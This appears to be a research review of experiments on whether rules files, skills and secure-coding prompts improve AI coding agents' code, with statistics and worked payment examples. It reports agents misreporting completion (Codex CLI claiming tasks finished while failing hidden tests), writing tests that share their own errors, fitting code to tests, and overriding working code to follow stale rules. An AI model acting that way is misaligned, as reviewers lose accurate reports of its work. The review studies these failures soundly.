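|---|---|---|
| First line of a commit has at most 71 characters | Count the characters | Nothing |
| Subject line of a commit is in the past tense | Look for "-ed" or a listed irregular verb | Irregular verbs missing from the list |
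| Never use "npm run compile" | Intercept the command | The same compilation started another way |
| Imported code has a compatible licence | Examine new files in the folder for outside code | Imported code placed elsewhere |
| Do not use another component's storage keys | Ask a language model | Any case the model misunderstands |
| A retried payment never creates a second transaction | Send one payment twice and count the transactions | Simultaneous retries |

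Dang and colleagues separated the rules a program can check from those that need judgement by trying to write down exactly what would count as breaking each rule. If that required a word such as "reasonably" or "appropriate", they left the rule out. About one in six rules (294 of 1,759) ended up with an exact check. A team could probably write exact checks for a larger share of its rules, because the researchers also excluded duplicates, recommendations and rules about things that a benchmark run does not produce, such as discussions with reviewers.

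Checking whether code follows a design rule often takes judgement. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) takes design rules from developers' discussions and assesses separately whether each rule applies to a patch and whether the patch satisfies it. Either assessment can be wrong, so a pass is weaker evidence of compliance than a pass from an exact check.

Many other rules are vague. Zhou and colleagues leave a rule inactive if its meaning remains unclear, and keep it as guidance if it is clear but they can't produce a reliable check. Sharma interprets vague rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three competing tools throughout the project. The strict reading catches more violations but also raises more of the false alarms Hatton warned about. A developer can at least read the generated check and correct it if it doesn't match what they meant.

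The easiest check for the payment rule would search the code for a key attached to every payment request, but it would pass an app that creates a new key for each retry. Sending the same payment twice is a better check because it measures what the customer cares about. It is also an ordinary software test that a team could run whether or not the agent had seen the rule.

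## Experiments on whether rules make code more correct

An agent can follow every rule and still write code that doesn't work, so researchers have also given agents the same tasks with and without rules and compared the resulting code, usually by running hidden tests on it.

### Rules files and task success

Gloaguen and colleagues collected 138 tasks, all bug fixes or new features, from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had committed rules files. Agents using four models, all now old, each attempted every task once with the developers' file, once with a file generated by its own setup command, and once with no file. An attempt succeeded only if the code passed every test.

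| Model | No file | Machine-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the machine-written files lowered it by about two points. On another 300 tasks, from well-known projects without rules files, machine-written files lowered the rate by half a point. The machine-written files also made the agents 20% to 23% more expensive to run, and the developers' files raised costs too.

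The gain of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance. Its p-value is 0.21, which means that if the files had no effect, about 21% of such experiments would still show a difference at least this large. But this doesn't show that the files had no effect. The 95% confidence interval, estimated from the p-value, is roughly −1 to +6 points, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers calculated a 95% interval in each of many experiments, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

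The data are therefore consistent with slight harm, no effect or a modest benefit. A ten-point gain fits them poorly, so the earlier example, in which rules raise the share of correct changes from 80% to 90%, is probably too optimistic for ordinary rules files.

Rules files written by developers outperformed machine-written ones, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038). Reviewers should therefore ask who wrote a project's rules file, especially since Zarzycki found signs of copying or AI help in about a third of popular projects' files.

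### Why following the rules may not help

The agents in this experiment generally followed the files' instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. Agents with a rules file also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost.

But the files mostly contained information that the agents could find for themselves. Eight of the 12 files written by developers included an overview of the code, yet agents with a rules file took at least as many steps to reach the files they needed to change as agents without one. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation from the projects, machine-written files raised the success rate by 2.7 points on average. So a rules file that is useful in a project with no documentation can be redundant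 in one with a good README.

Agents also failed for reasons that a rules file could hardly address. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex, both on older models, up to 17 tasks from three Python projects and examined the attempts that came closest to passing. One task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's code waited for a request to fail and then tried again. In another, the agent had learned the relevant rule from the code but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri repeated both tasks with the projects' real rules files, which never turned a failing task into a passing one.

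The payment rule has the same limitation, since repeating it doesn't make an agent better at concurrent programming. The agent may attach a key to each request so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice, and still write a lookup that lets two simultaneous requests through.

Rules can save time even when they don't improve the result. One project's rules file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that file in the prompt, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7. In an experiment by Lulla and colleagues, summarised in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, an agent also finished sooner and produced less text when it had a rules file. Whether rules increase or reduce the time and text an agent needs probably depends on whether they add work or remove it.

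### What a null result can rule out

In Khatri's experiment, Claude Code passed 53.3% of its attempts without a rules file and 55.6% with one. Codex passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. Khatri estimates that any effect was smaller than 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex.

These limits are less reassuring than they seem because most of the tasks were either so easy that an agent always passed (a ceiling effect) or so hard that it always failed (a floor effect). Rules can't improve the result on a task the agent already passes every time, and they are unlikely to change it on one far beyond the agent's ability. Including many such tasks pulls the average difference towards zero and narrows the interval without adding information about the tasks where a rules file might matter.

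Khatri also simulated how often an experiment of this size would detect a real effect. Even if rules files raised the success rate by 30 percentage points, such an experiment would miss the improvement 43% of the time. Detecting a 10-point improvement 80% of the time would require about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri therefore doesn't present the result as proof that the files have no effect.

The same difficulty arose in a more carefully planned study, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026). Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code before running the experiment, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Four agents added features to small web applications for payments, scheduling and similar work under three conditions: with no rules file, with a 278-word rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length but no checkable rules. The rules covered common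 hazards, such as rounding errors in money and insecure password storage.

Automatic checkers searched the finished code for eight kinds of bug and flagged 31 places. Dhuri read each one without knowing which file the agent had received, and all 31 were false alarms. No agent had written a real bug of these kinds under any condition, so the rules had none to prevent. Dhuri acknowledges that this is "not proof" that the rules have "no effect". In an earlier experiment by Dhuri, in which models wrote code in a single turn, a similar page of rules did reduce such bugs.

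The hidden tests also left little room for improvement. Agents passed 98.2% of them without the rules file, so the file could have raised the score by at most 1.8 percentage points but could have lowered it by much more.

### When a general rule clashes with the task

For one of Dhuri's four agents, the rules file lowered the score a great deal.

| Agent | Projects compared | Tests passed without the file | Tests passed with the file | Change in points (95% interval) |
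|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20 | 98.5% | 97.2% | −1.4 (−5.8 to 2.1) |
| Codex CLI | 12 | 99.0% | 67.7% | −31.2 (−53.2 to −11.3) |
| Gemini CLI | 12 | 96.0% | 97.8% | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 12 | 99.1% | 96.7% | −2.4 (−7.1 to 0.0) |

Gemini CLI scored the same with and without the file in all 12 projects that Dhuri could compare. Its two averages differ because one includes an extra project. Dhuri calculated the intervals by resampling the observed differences, and resampling 12 zeros can only produce zero, so Gemini CLI's interval has no width even though the true effect isn't known exactly.

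Codex CLI's drop came from a rule very similar to the one in the running example. The file required any operation that might be retried, such as a payment call, to check for a unique key from the caller before taking effect. Its other instructions to agents were to "implement exactly what each task asks" and to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex CLI applied the key rule to operations where the task hadn't called for keys, including one that issued access credentials. The hidden tests followed the task's description and sent no keys, so they failed because the code rejected any request without one.

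The agent's reading is defensible, and the tests reflect Dhuri's own view of what the tasks required. But the harm to a real shop could be serious. If the shop's existing app doesn't send keys and the server starts requiring them, the server will reject every payment.

Codex CLI passed every hidden test with the neutral file, so the rules probably caused the drop, not extra text alone. The drop occurred in six of the 12 projects, and in all six the agent's messages mentioned the added key requirement.

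Codex CLI's completion messages would have misled a reviewer. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, it reported that the task was complete although its code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. The code had passed the agent's own tests because those tests were based on the same interpretation of the rule. All 11 steps came from four three-step projects in which later steps inherited the first error, so they are closer to four independent mistakes than to 11.

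Skills can cause similar clashes. In one case from *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the task was to add four files to a named folder. The skill contained a template for that kind of file, but the template's first line named a different folder. Without the skill, the agent passed all 16 checks. With it, the agent put the files in the folder named in the template and passed two. Across the benchmark, adding a skill lowered the score by at least 50 points in 118 comparisons. In 39 of these, the tests found that the agent left out or misplaced a required file only when it had the skill.

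### When the rules are out of date

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, created 40 small Python projects in which the rules file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. For example, a file might tell the agent to print messages although every existing module wrote them to a log. Claude Code (with Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) then added a feature to each project.

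The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned it in only two of 80. In 20 runs it changed working code to match the outdated file, and 17 of those runs broke the project's original tests.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive the two sources. The harness passes the rules file to the model as an instruction, but the model sees the code only as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that hostile text hidden in a file or web page can't take control of the agent, and the same ranking places an outdated rule above the code.

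The tested remedy was one sentence in the user's own instruction file that told agents to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation, and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the share of runs that passed all the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

This sentence could be harmful when the code is outdated, a case the experiment didn't test because the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. Ghimire and Damian found that many rules describe an architecture that a team wants but hasn't yet built. An agent told to prefer the existing code might copy the shop's older mobile checkout and leave out the payment keys. Asking the agent to report the conflict is useful whichever source is outdated, because someone who knows the project can then decide which is right.

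*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' choices with and without a written standard. Agents chose the better of two implementations in every scored decision when a standard supported it, in 33% when there was no standard, and in none when the standard prescribed the worse one. Having a rule can therefore be much better than having none if the rule is sound, but worse if it is not. Xu and Wu cite an example from this work in which agents followed a stale rule and used floating-point numbers for money, which can introduce rounding errors, even though the existing code stored it as whole cents.

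The damage is harder to see when the outdated line concerns how to work. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* tested three real instructions that had become outdated, using 22 bugs and 732 runs. Agents fixed nearly every bug whether the researchers left the instruction as it was, corrected it or removed it. However, one instruction was a test command for a folder that had since moved. In 19 of 40 runs with this command, Sonnet 5.5's first check of its fix ran no tests, although the system often reported that the command had succeeded. The agents generally recovered within a few steps, but none corrected the rules file. A reviewer who relies on a log of the agent's work should therefore check how many tests ran, not just whether the command succeeded.

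### Knowledge the model lacks

Rules should help most when they contain facts that the agent needs and can't work out. Mohammadi and colleagues tested an extreme case by inventing four software libraries and asking models to update code from one version of each library to the next. Each task had 12 requirements. Without the documentation or the source code, none of 154 attempts met any requirement. When the prompt contained the list of changes and the source files, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine, and 213 met all 12.

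Models predictably failed to guess the details of imaginary libraries. Without those details, some reported that they were blocked, while others guessed a value or made up the missing file. If a payment provider deletes each key after a day, an agent without that information may treat keys as permanent. A rule giving the one-day limit would probably help more than an instruction to handle retries carefully.

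*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested expert-written skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, using 18 combinations of model and harness, with models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, perhaps because models already know more about ordinary programming than about specialised scientific procedures.

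The skills that helped most supplied details such as the quirks of a data source, the exact format of an output file, or a script with suitable settings. Short and medium-length skills added about 19 to 21 points, but the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7. In a separate test on three of the combinations, agents wrote their own skills before attempting the tasks. Their success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than without skills, partly because some of the skills contained confidently stated errors.

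The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates what a typical team should expect, partly because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also did not compare skills with irrelevant text of the same length. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that random rules improved an agent's performance as much as expert-written ones did, so part of the benefit of a rules file or skill may not come from the advice in it. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) adds that most experiments give the agent a skill hand-picked for the task, whereas in ordinary use the agent has to choose from whatever its user has installed.

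Han and colleagues found far less benefit from public skills for software engineering. They tested 98 skills on ten tasks each, using four combinations of smaller models and harnesses. The average score rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly, two hurt significantly, and the other 92 had no detectable effect. With only ten tasks per skill, the experiment could have missed modest effects, and chance alone could account for about five significant results.

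The largest benefit came from a skill for Viper, a library that reads a program's settings, which raised scores by 17.7 points on average. This is unlikely to be luck, because the skill helped in all four combinations and every run with it used the library. Only half of the runs without the skill used the library, and in the rest the model often wrote a faulty substitute. The test favoured the skills, because a language model wrote the tasks from each skill's contents, yet most skills still made little difference.

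Another skill, which covered the testing tool Vitest, raised the score of Codex with GPT-5.4-mini by 41 points but brought no consistent benefit to the other three combinations of agent and model. That pairing gained because, without the skill, it installed the necessary tools in only four of ten tasks and otherwise submitted code it had not tested with them. The other combinations already installed the tools in nine or ten tasks. A team that changes its model may therefore lose the benefit of a skill or no longer need it.

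Specialist scientific software is a more promising use. SciPy's *Vibes, meet rigor* (2026), a conference talk, describes a coding exam for Starsim, a library for modelling the spread of disease. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70% without help and 91% with a set of skills and additional software tools. The researchers added the skills and tools together, so the result doesn't show how much the written advice contributed. The exam and the skills also both drew on Starsim's documentation, so they may have been unusually well matched. Claude Code drafted the skills, and Starsim's core developers then corrected them, a step missing from the self-written skills that lowered scores in SkillsBench.

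## Experiments on secure-coding rules

OpenSSF and Cisco both present their security rules as a way to keep vulnerabilities out of AI-generated code. Researchers have often tested similar advice, with seemingly contradictory results. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) found that security instructions lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, while other experiments produced reductions of 56%, 77% and 94.5%.

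### Points and percentages

Blain and Noiseux gave five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same 50 programming tasks with and without instructions to apply security best practices, guard against integer overflow and write production-ready code. With the instructions, the number of vulnerable programs fell from 162 to 152 out of 250. Mistral Large improved the most, with its share of vulnerable programs falling from 66% to 54%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed the same and Llama 3.3 wrote one more vulnerable program. A difference of ten programs could easily be due to chance.

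In *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models*, Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 202 Python tasks, each likely to produce a known type of flaw, and collected ten programs per task. When they added a sentence describing the model as a very security-aware developer, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 7.43% to 3.27%, a 56% reduction.

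*Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* (Kharma, Alkhanafseh and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that classifies each task and adds matching advice to the prompt, such as which encryption method to use and how to generate its random values. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote programs in C, Java and Python. On LLMSecEval, a public set of 150 tasks based on common security flaws, the advice cut the number of flaws a scanner reported from 73 to 4, or by 94.5%. On the team's own set of 200 tasks, the number fell from 92 to 39, or by 57.6%.

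*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) reports the 77% as the best result in an experiment by Aldosari and Aldawsari, who tested three open models. Their tests included some in which the models were given advice about specific weaknesses.

The large figures are all relative reductions, while the 4-point drop is absolute. The table shows both measures for the experiments with full counts.

| Advice and tasks | Without the advice | With the advice | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
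|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, five models | 64.8% of programs vulnerable | 60.8% | 4.0 points | 6% |
| One general sentence, GPT-4o | 7.4% of programs vulnerable | 3.3% | 4.2 points | 56% |
| Task-specific advice, the team's own tasks | 5.1 findings per 100 programs | 2.2 | 2.9 findings | 58% |
| Task-specific advice, LLMSecEval | 5.4 findings per 100 programs | 0.3 | 5.1 findings | 95% |

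The two experiments found similar absolute reductions in vulnerability rates, though this is partly a coincidence because their tasks and measures differ. Their relative reductions differ so much mainly because the first experiment started with a vulnerability rate about nine times as high as the second. Both experiments tested GPT-4o, and the absolute drop for that model was larger in the first (66% to 58%), even though its results seemed discouraging.

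Relative reductions from a small base can also depend on a few cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's Java programs accounted for 46 of the 73 findings on LLMSecEval, including 24 errors that the code failed to catch. Without those programs, findings still fell from 27 to 2.

A reviewer cares most about how many vulnerable programs remain, and the experiments disagree widely on this, with figures of 60.8% and 3.3%. Much of the disagreement is due to how the researchers looked for flaws.

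### What each detector can find

Most of these experiments used static scanners, which search code for known dangerous patterns. Blain and Noiseux's system also uses a solver, a program that searches for an input that satisfies a set of mathematical conditions. If the conditions describe a fault, any input the solver finds will trigger it.

A typical case is a C program that reserves memory for n whole numbers of four bytes each:

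malloc(n * sizeof(int))

If the computer does this multiplication in 32 bits, results wrap around to zero at 2³². With n = 2³⁰ + 1, the program needs 2³² + 4 bytes but reserves only 4. It then writes past the end of the reserved memory, which can crash the program or let an attacker take control of it.

The solver found inputs of this kind for 90 of the 250 programs written without security instructions. Two common scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, flagged only two of the 90, both for a different danger in the code. A third scanner, CodeQL, flagged none. An experiment that relied on these scanners would miss nearly all such flaws with or without the advice, so it would measure only the advice's effect on flaws that scanners recognise.

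However, the solver's proofs depend on its assumptions. C programs on 64-bit computers usually do this multiplication in 64 bits, where the same value of n would not wrap around. Another 72 of the 162 programs counted as vulnerable matched a suspicious pattern but had no proof from the solver. Blain and Noiseux did trigger faults in six of seven selected programs by running them with hostile inputs, but they founded the company that makes the detector. Their rates probably overstate the danger in practice, though rates from scanners that miss whole classes of flaw are too low.

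Results can depend as much on how vulnerabilities are counted as on which tool is used. Bruni and colleagues counted a program as vulnerable only if Semgrep and CodeQL both reported the flaw they expected from that task. This reduces false alarms but ignores every other flaw. When they counted all findings from either scanner, the average fell only from 1.27 to 1.09 findings per program. The same sentence in the prompt reduced vulnerabilities by 56% on the first measure and 14% on the second.

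Adding a security precaution to a program can increase the number of problems a scanner reports. In Kharma and colleagues' experiment, the C programs had four findings of the highest severity without task-specific advice and ten with it. Most of the increase came from programs that, with the advice, included code to erase secrets from memory but used a command that the compiler may remove. A program with no code to erase secrets would not have triggered that warning.

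Code may also avoid the patterns a scanner looks for without becoming safer. In *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues ask whether the reported improvements reflect real reasoning about security or only hide vulnerabilities from detection. A working attack is better evidence of a real flaw than a scanner's warning, but attack tests find only the flaws that somebody thought to attack.

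Surikov notes that static analysis misses logic errors and race conditions (errors in which the outcome depends on the timing of two operations). A double charge caused by simultaneous retries is both a logic error and a race condition, so a scan is unlikely to detect it.

### Naming the danger and supplying the fix

Surikov describes a consensus that advice about specific weaknesses works better than general security instructions, but one of the experiments cited for this found the opposite. Bruni and colleagues found that describing the expected weaknesses to GPT-4o-mini reduced vulnerable programs by 28%, while the general sentence about a security-aware developer reduced them by 47%. On GPT-3.5, both prompts made the code worse, and describing the weaknesses did more harm.

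*An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) also found that naming weaknesses in prompts helped little. It tested five older models with prompts that included relevant entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of security flaws. The entries changed which flaws appeared but did not significantly reduce their number.

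Several of the same researchers worked on the study that reported the 94.5% result. It concluded that a list of weaknesses seldom helps unless it comes with concrete remedies, so the newer system tells the model what to do. On the study's own tasks, the plain instruction "Write secure code" raised the number of findings from 92 to 100, while the detailed advice cut it to 39. The models were the same, so this is good evidence that the content of the advice matters, at least for flaws that the scanner can find.

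This fits the earlier finding that skills help most when they supply details the model lacks. It may also explain why Blain and Noiseux's instruction to guard against integer overflow had almost no effect on memory flaws. The instruction did not specify the check that the code should perform before reserving memory. Nobody has tested that explanation by adding the check to the same prompt.

*Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides further support. In its published example, the original prompt already asks the model to make sure the code is secure, and the improved prompt adds particular risks to prevent. With the original prompts, more than 56% of the programs from each of eight models were vulnerable. The improved prompts lowered the vulnerability rate by 37% to 45%, depending on the model.

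A clearer task description may also make generated code safer, even if it contains no security advice. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) described 165 Python tasks to models at four levels of clarity, without mentioning security. The models wrote insecure code more often when the description was vague or contradictory.

### Giving the answer away

Suppose the shop's owner tells an agent, "Let customers download a receipt by entering its file name." Safe code has to block two attacks that the request doesn't mention. A customer could type something like "../../settings" to leave the receipts folder and open the shop's private files, an attack called path traversal. A customer could also type the name of somebody else's receipt.

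A researcher who designs this task to test for path traversal already knows about the first attack. If the prompt includes "Check that the file is inside the receipts folder", the agent only has to write a familiar check. It doesn't have to notice that a file name from a customer may be an attack, which a real author could easily miss. If the researcher then counts only path traversal flaws, the program passes even though every customer can read everyone else's receipts.

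Suppose an agent notices the danger in 60% of such tasks and, when it does, writes a correct check 95% of the time. With only the owner's request, it would deliberately protect the page in about 57% of cases (0.60 × 0.95). If the prompt names the danger, the figure rises to 95%. An experiment with such prompts measures whether agents can fix a known problem, but gives little evidence of whether they would have found it themselves.

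Bruni and colleagues acknowledge that prompts based on the expected weakness have limited practical use for this reason. Even without such advice, a variable name or comment in a benchmark task can reveal the expected weakness. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) uses a set of 1,404 tasks whose makers removed such clues.

Real requests contain few such clues. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined 82,843 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that contained code, and found that users rarely asked about the code's security. Most rules files don't mention security either.

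The system that achieved the 94.5% reduction avoids the most obvious form of this problem, because a language model chooses the advice from the task description without being told which flaw to expect. However, both the advice and LLMSecEval draw on the CWE catalogue, so the advice probably covers the benchmark better than the hazards of a particular shop. The team's own tasks are also small, and the project's GitHub page, *Mitigation-Aware Prompt Engineering for Secure Code Generation (MA-CoT)*, describes them as self-contained functions and files. In a whole application, the code that checks who may read a receipt could be several files away from the code that opens it.

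An agent given a published rule set, such as Project CodeGuard or OpenSSF's guide, faces the harder version of the task because it has to recognise which of many rules apply. These experiments suggest that a rule with a concrete remedy, such as OpenSSF's advice to use parameterised queries, is more promising than a general request for secure code. But none of them tested either rule set, so they don't show how many vulnerabilities either one prevents.

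### Better models and tuned prompts

The same advice can have opposite effects on different models. Bruni and colleagues' sentence about a security-aware developer increased vulnerable programs by 8% on GPT-3.5 but reduced them by 47% on GPT-4o-mini and 56% on GPT-4o. One possible reason is that newer models follow instructions better.

As models improve, however, there may be fewer flaws for the advice to correct. Surikov had four Claude models write programs for 26 LLMSecEval tasks, then asked each model to revise its code using a list of suspected flaws and security guidance. Opus 4.8 wrote the cleanest first drafts, with 0.82 scanner findings per program, and revision removed only 9% of those findings. Sonnet 5's first drafts had 1.44 per program, and revision removed 54%. In Dhuri's experiment, there were no bugs for the rules to prevent. None of these experiments used the strongest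 models available in late 2026.

*SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to fit the advice to each model automatically. The system gives a model ordinary Python tasks, scans the code with Semgrep, and sends the findings to another language model, which revises the first model's standing instructions. After repeated revisions, the instructions reduced vulnerabilities on new tasks by up to 48%, with little change in the share of programs that passed tests. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

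Before this tuning, the models wrote vulnerable code 23% of the time, even when the researchers asked for secure production code. The researchers had selected tasks that tended to produce vulnerable code, so this rate isn't typical. Of 203 tasks from real sessions with coding agents, 22 (11%) introduced at least one new finding.

The competing advice may also have been weak. As printed, the prompt labelled "Secure" asks for production code with debugging turned off but doesn't mention security. The prompt meant to tell the model about specific weaknesses says the code will undergo a security scan but doesn't name any. The experiment is therefore better evidence that tuned instructions help than that ordinary security rules fail.

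Einstein and colleagues used Semgrep both to guide the revisions and to evaluate the result, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding the patterns Semgrep detects. The tuned instructions also did not reduce code injection or missing login checks. The researchers suspect that login checks depend on wider design decisions than a single-file program can capture.

The tuned instructions worked particularly well alongside a scanner. When the system returned the scanner's findings to the model and asked it to try again, a few attempts with the tuned instructions could leave fewer vulnerable programs than 30 attempts with the ordinary prompts. However, the tuning cost about $150 on average in this experiment, and a team may need to repeat it after changing models.

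### When secure code becomes vulnerable

Security advice could also make some programs worse. Ma and colleagues compared pairs of programs that the same model wrote before and after receiving more specific advice. When the user's request conflicted with good security, such as a request to turn off a check on a website's identity, up to 19% of the pairs went from secure to vulnerable. If the reported net gain of 12 percentage points refers to the same programs, another 31% improved.

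Chance alone could explain these regressions. Each model wrote five programs for every prompt, with random variation between them, and the researchers paired each program written from an original prompt with one written from the improved prompt. In these tasks, 52% of programs were vulnerable with the original prompts, so the net gain implies 40% with the improved ones. If the two programs in a pair were unrelated, the original prompt would produce a secure program and the improved prompt a vulnerable one in 19% of pairs (0.48 × 0.40), which matches the reported rate.

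The 19% therefore doesn't show that the advice turned secure code into vulnerable code. To test this, the researchers could run the original prompts twice and count how many pairs go from secure to vulnerable with no change in the advice. The net gain is more informative, but it may not be due to the advice alone, because the researchers also rewrote the requests for these tasks to reduce the conflict.

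Surikov's evidence of regressions is stronger because each model revised an existing program. Between 15% and 22% of the revisions introduced a type of scanner finding that the original program didn't have. Giving the model the original findings reduced this problem for three of the four models, but did not eliminate it. An agent's report that it has fixed a vulnerability is therefore a reason to scan the whole program again, not just the lines that caused the first warning.

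### Secure code that does not work

Experiments on secure-coding rules need to measure whether the code works as well as how often it has vulnerabilities. If they measured only the vulnerability rate, a payment page that rejected every payment would get a perfect score, because it would never leak a card number.

Suppose that without advice 80% of programs work, and 30% of those are vulnerable. Then 56% of all programs both work and are secure. If the advice halves the vulnerable share to 15% but only 60% of programs now work, the share that both work and are secure falls to 51%. Researchers could truthfully report that the advice halved the share of working programs with vulnerabilities, even though it produced fewer working, secure programs.

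*LLM-CSEC* (2025) evaluated C and C++ code. In one comparison, asking the model to act as a secure assistant reduced the share of tasks with finished code from 99% to 74%. If the remaining programs were no safer than before, the total number of vulnerabilities would still fall by about a quarter because there would be fewer programs.

Bruni and colleagues ran a small test of GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. The general security sentence barely changed the success rate, which was 86.7% with it and 86.8% without it. Asking the model to criticise and rewrite its own code was one of the best ways to reduce vulnerabilities, but it lowered the success rate to about 77%. The HumanEval problems were not the security tasks, so the two sets of results don't show how many programs were both secure and correct.

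Some benchmarks test the same program for both function and security. *SeCodePLT* (2024) sorts programs into those that fail functional tests, those that work but are vulnerable, and those that work and are secure. In its test of six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a security reminder increased the share of working, secure programs in every programming language.

Einstein and colleagues also report that 12.7% of all programs on their selected tasks passed the functional tests but were vulnerable. These made up more than half of the vulnerable programs, and a reviewer who ran only the functional tests would have accepted them. However, the models could see the tests while writing the code, so a pass is weaker evidence that the code works than it would be with hidden tests.

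BaxBench is a harder test that has models write the server side of web applications and then attacks the results. According to Kharma and colleagues, it shows that security failures remain common even when the application works. They also cite SecureAgentBench, a benchmark of realistic vulnerability scenarios, in which explicit security instructions alone didn't reliably produce secure code.

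## What tests and proofs add, and who should write them

A passing test shows that the program's output passed one check, for one input in one environment. A payment page might handle one lost reply correctly but still charge the customer twice after two lost replies in a row. How much confidence a passing test justifies therefore depends on who chose the inputs and who decided which outputs were correct.

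The second decision is often the harder one. A tool that feeds random inputs to a program can detect a crash whatever the program is for. But Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. In a double charge, for example, both payments succeed and nothing crashes, so a test fails only if its author knew there should be one payment. The written payment rule supplies that knowledge, so it may be more useful to whoever writes the tests than to the agent that writes the code.

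### How an author's own tests mislead

Coding agents often write the tests for their own code. Sion and April describe three ways those tests can pass and still mislead a reviewer.

An agent that works until every test passes may fit the code to the tests. It can stop at any program that passes, and far more programs pass a given set of tests than satisfy the whole specification. Agents sometimes write code that passes the tests without doing what the tests were meant to check.

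The same misreading may also appear in both the code and the tests, as when an agent takes "transaction" to mean a database row. In Dhuri's experiment, Codex CLI made a mistake about payment keys, and its own tests passed because they contained the same mistake.

Even an agent that understands the specification and writes correct code may test only the cases it thought of. If a later change breaks an untested case, the tests will still pass. That change may well come from another agent that relies on those tests to find out whether it has broken anything.

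Researchers measure the first problem by comparing visible tests, which the builder can run, with hidden tests of the same specification. Sion and April define the evaluation gap as:

evaluation gap = P(passes all visible tests) − P(passes all hidden tests)

If 95 of 100 payment pages pass the visible tests and 80 pass the hidden ones, the gap is 15 percentage points. A gap of zero doesn't prove the pages are correct, because the hidden tests may omit the same cases as the visible ones.

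### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests would detect mistakes. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If at least one test fails on a changed copy, called a mutant, the tests have "killed" it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

Here is a short payment function in Python. It stores each receipt under the customer and the payment key.

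```
def pay(user, key, amount):
    slot = (user, key)
    if slot in saved:
        return saved[slot]
    receipt = charge(user, amount)
    saved[slot] = receipt
    return receipt
```

The table shows how three tests respond to four mutants.

| Change to the code | Test 1: one payment causes one charge | Test 2: a retry adds no charge | Test 3: two customers with the same key each pay |
|---|---|---|---|
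| Skip the check for an earlier payment | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Never save the receipt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Store receipts under the key alone | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| End by returning the saved copy of the receipt | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test could kill it and it shouldn't count. Of the other three mutants, Test 1 kills none, Tests 1 and 2 together kill two, and all three tests together kill every one.

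Tests 1 and 2 run every line of the function, so they score 100% on coverage, a simpler measure of how much code runs during testing. They would still pass if the page gave one customer another customer's receipt. Sion and April cite a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which found that coverage is not strongly correlated with a test suite's ability to find faults after controlling for the number of tests.

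Tests with a perfect mutation score can still miss defects. Mutation testing alters existing code, so it may not reveal that a safeguard is missing, such as the protection against simultaneous retries that this function lacks. It also treats the original program as correct, so if the program and its tests reflect the same misreading of the specification, the tests can still get a high score.

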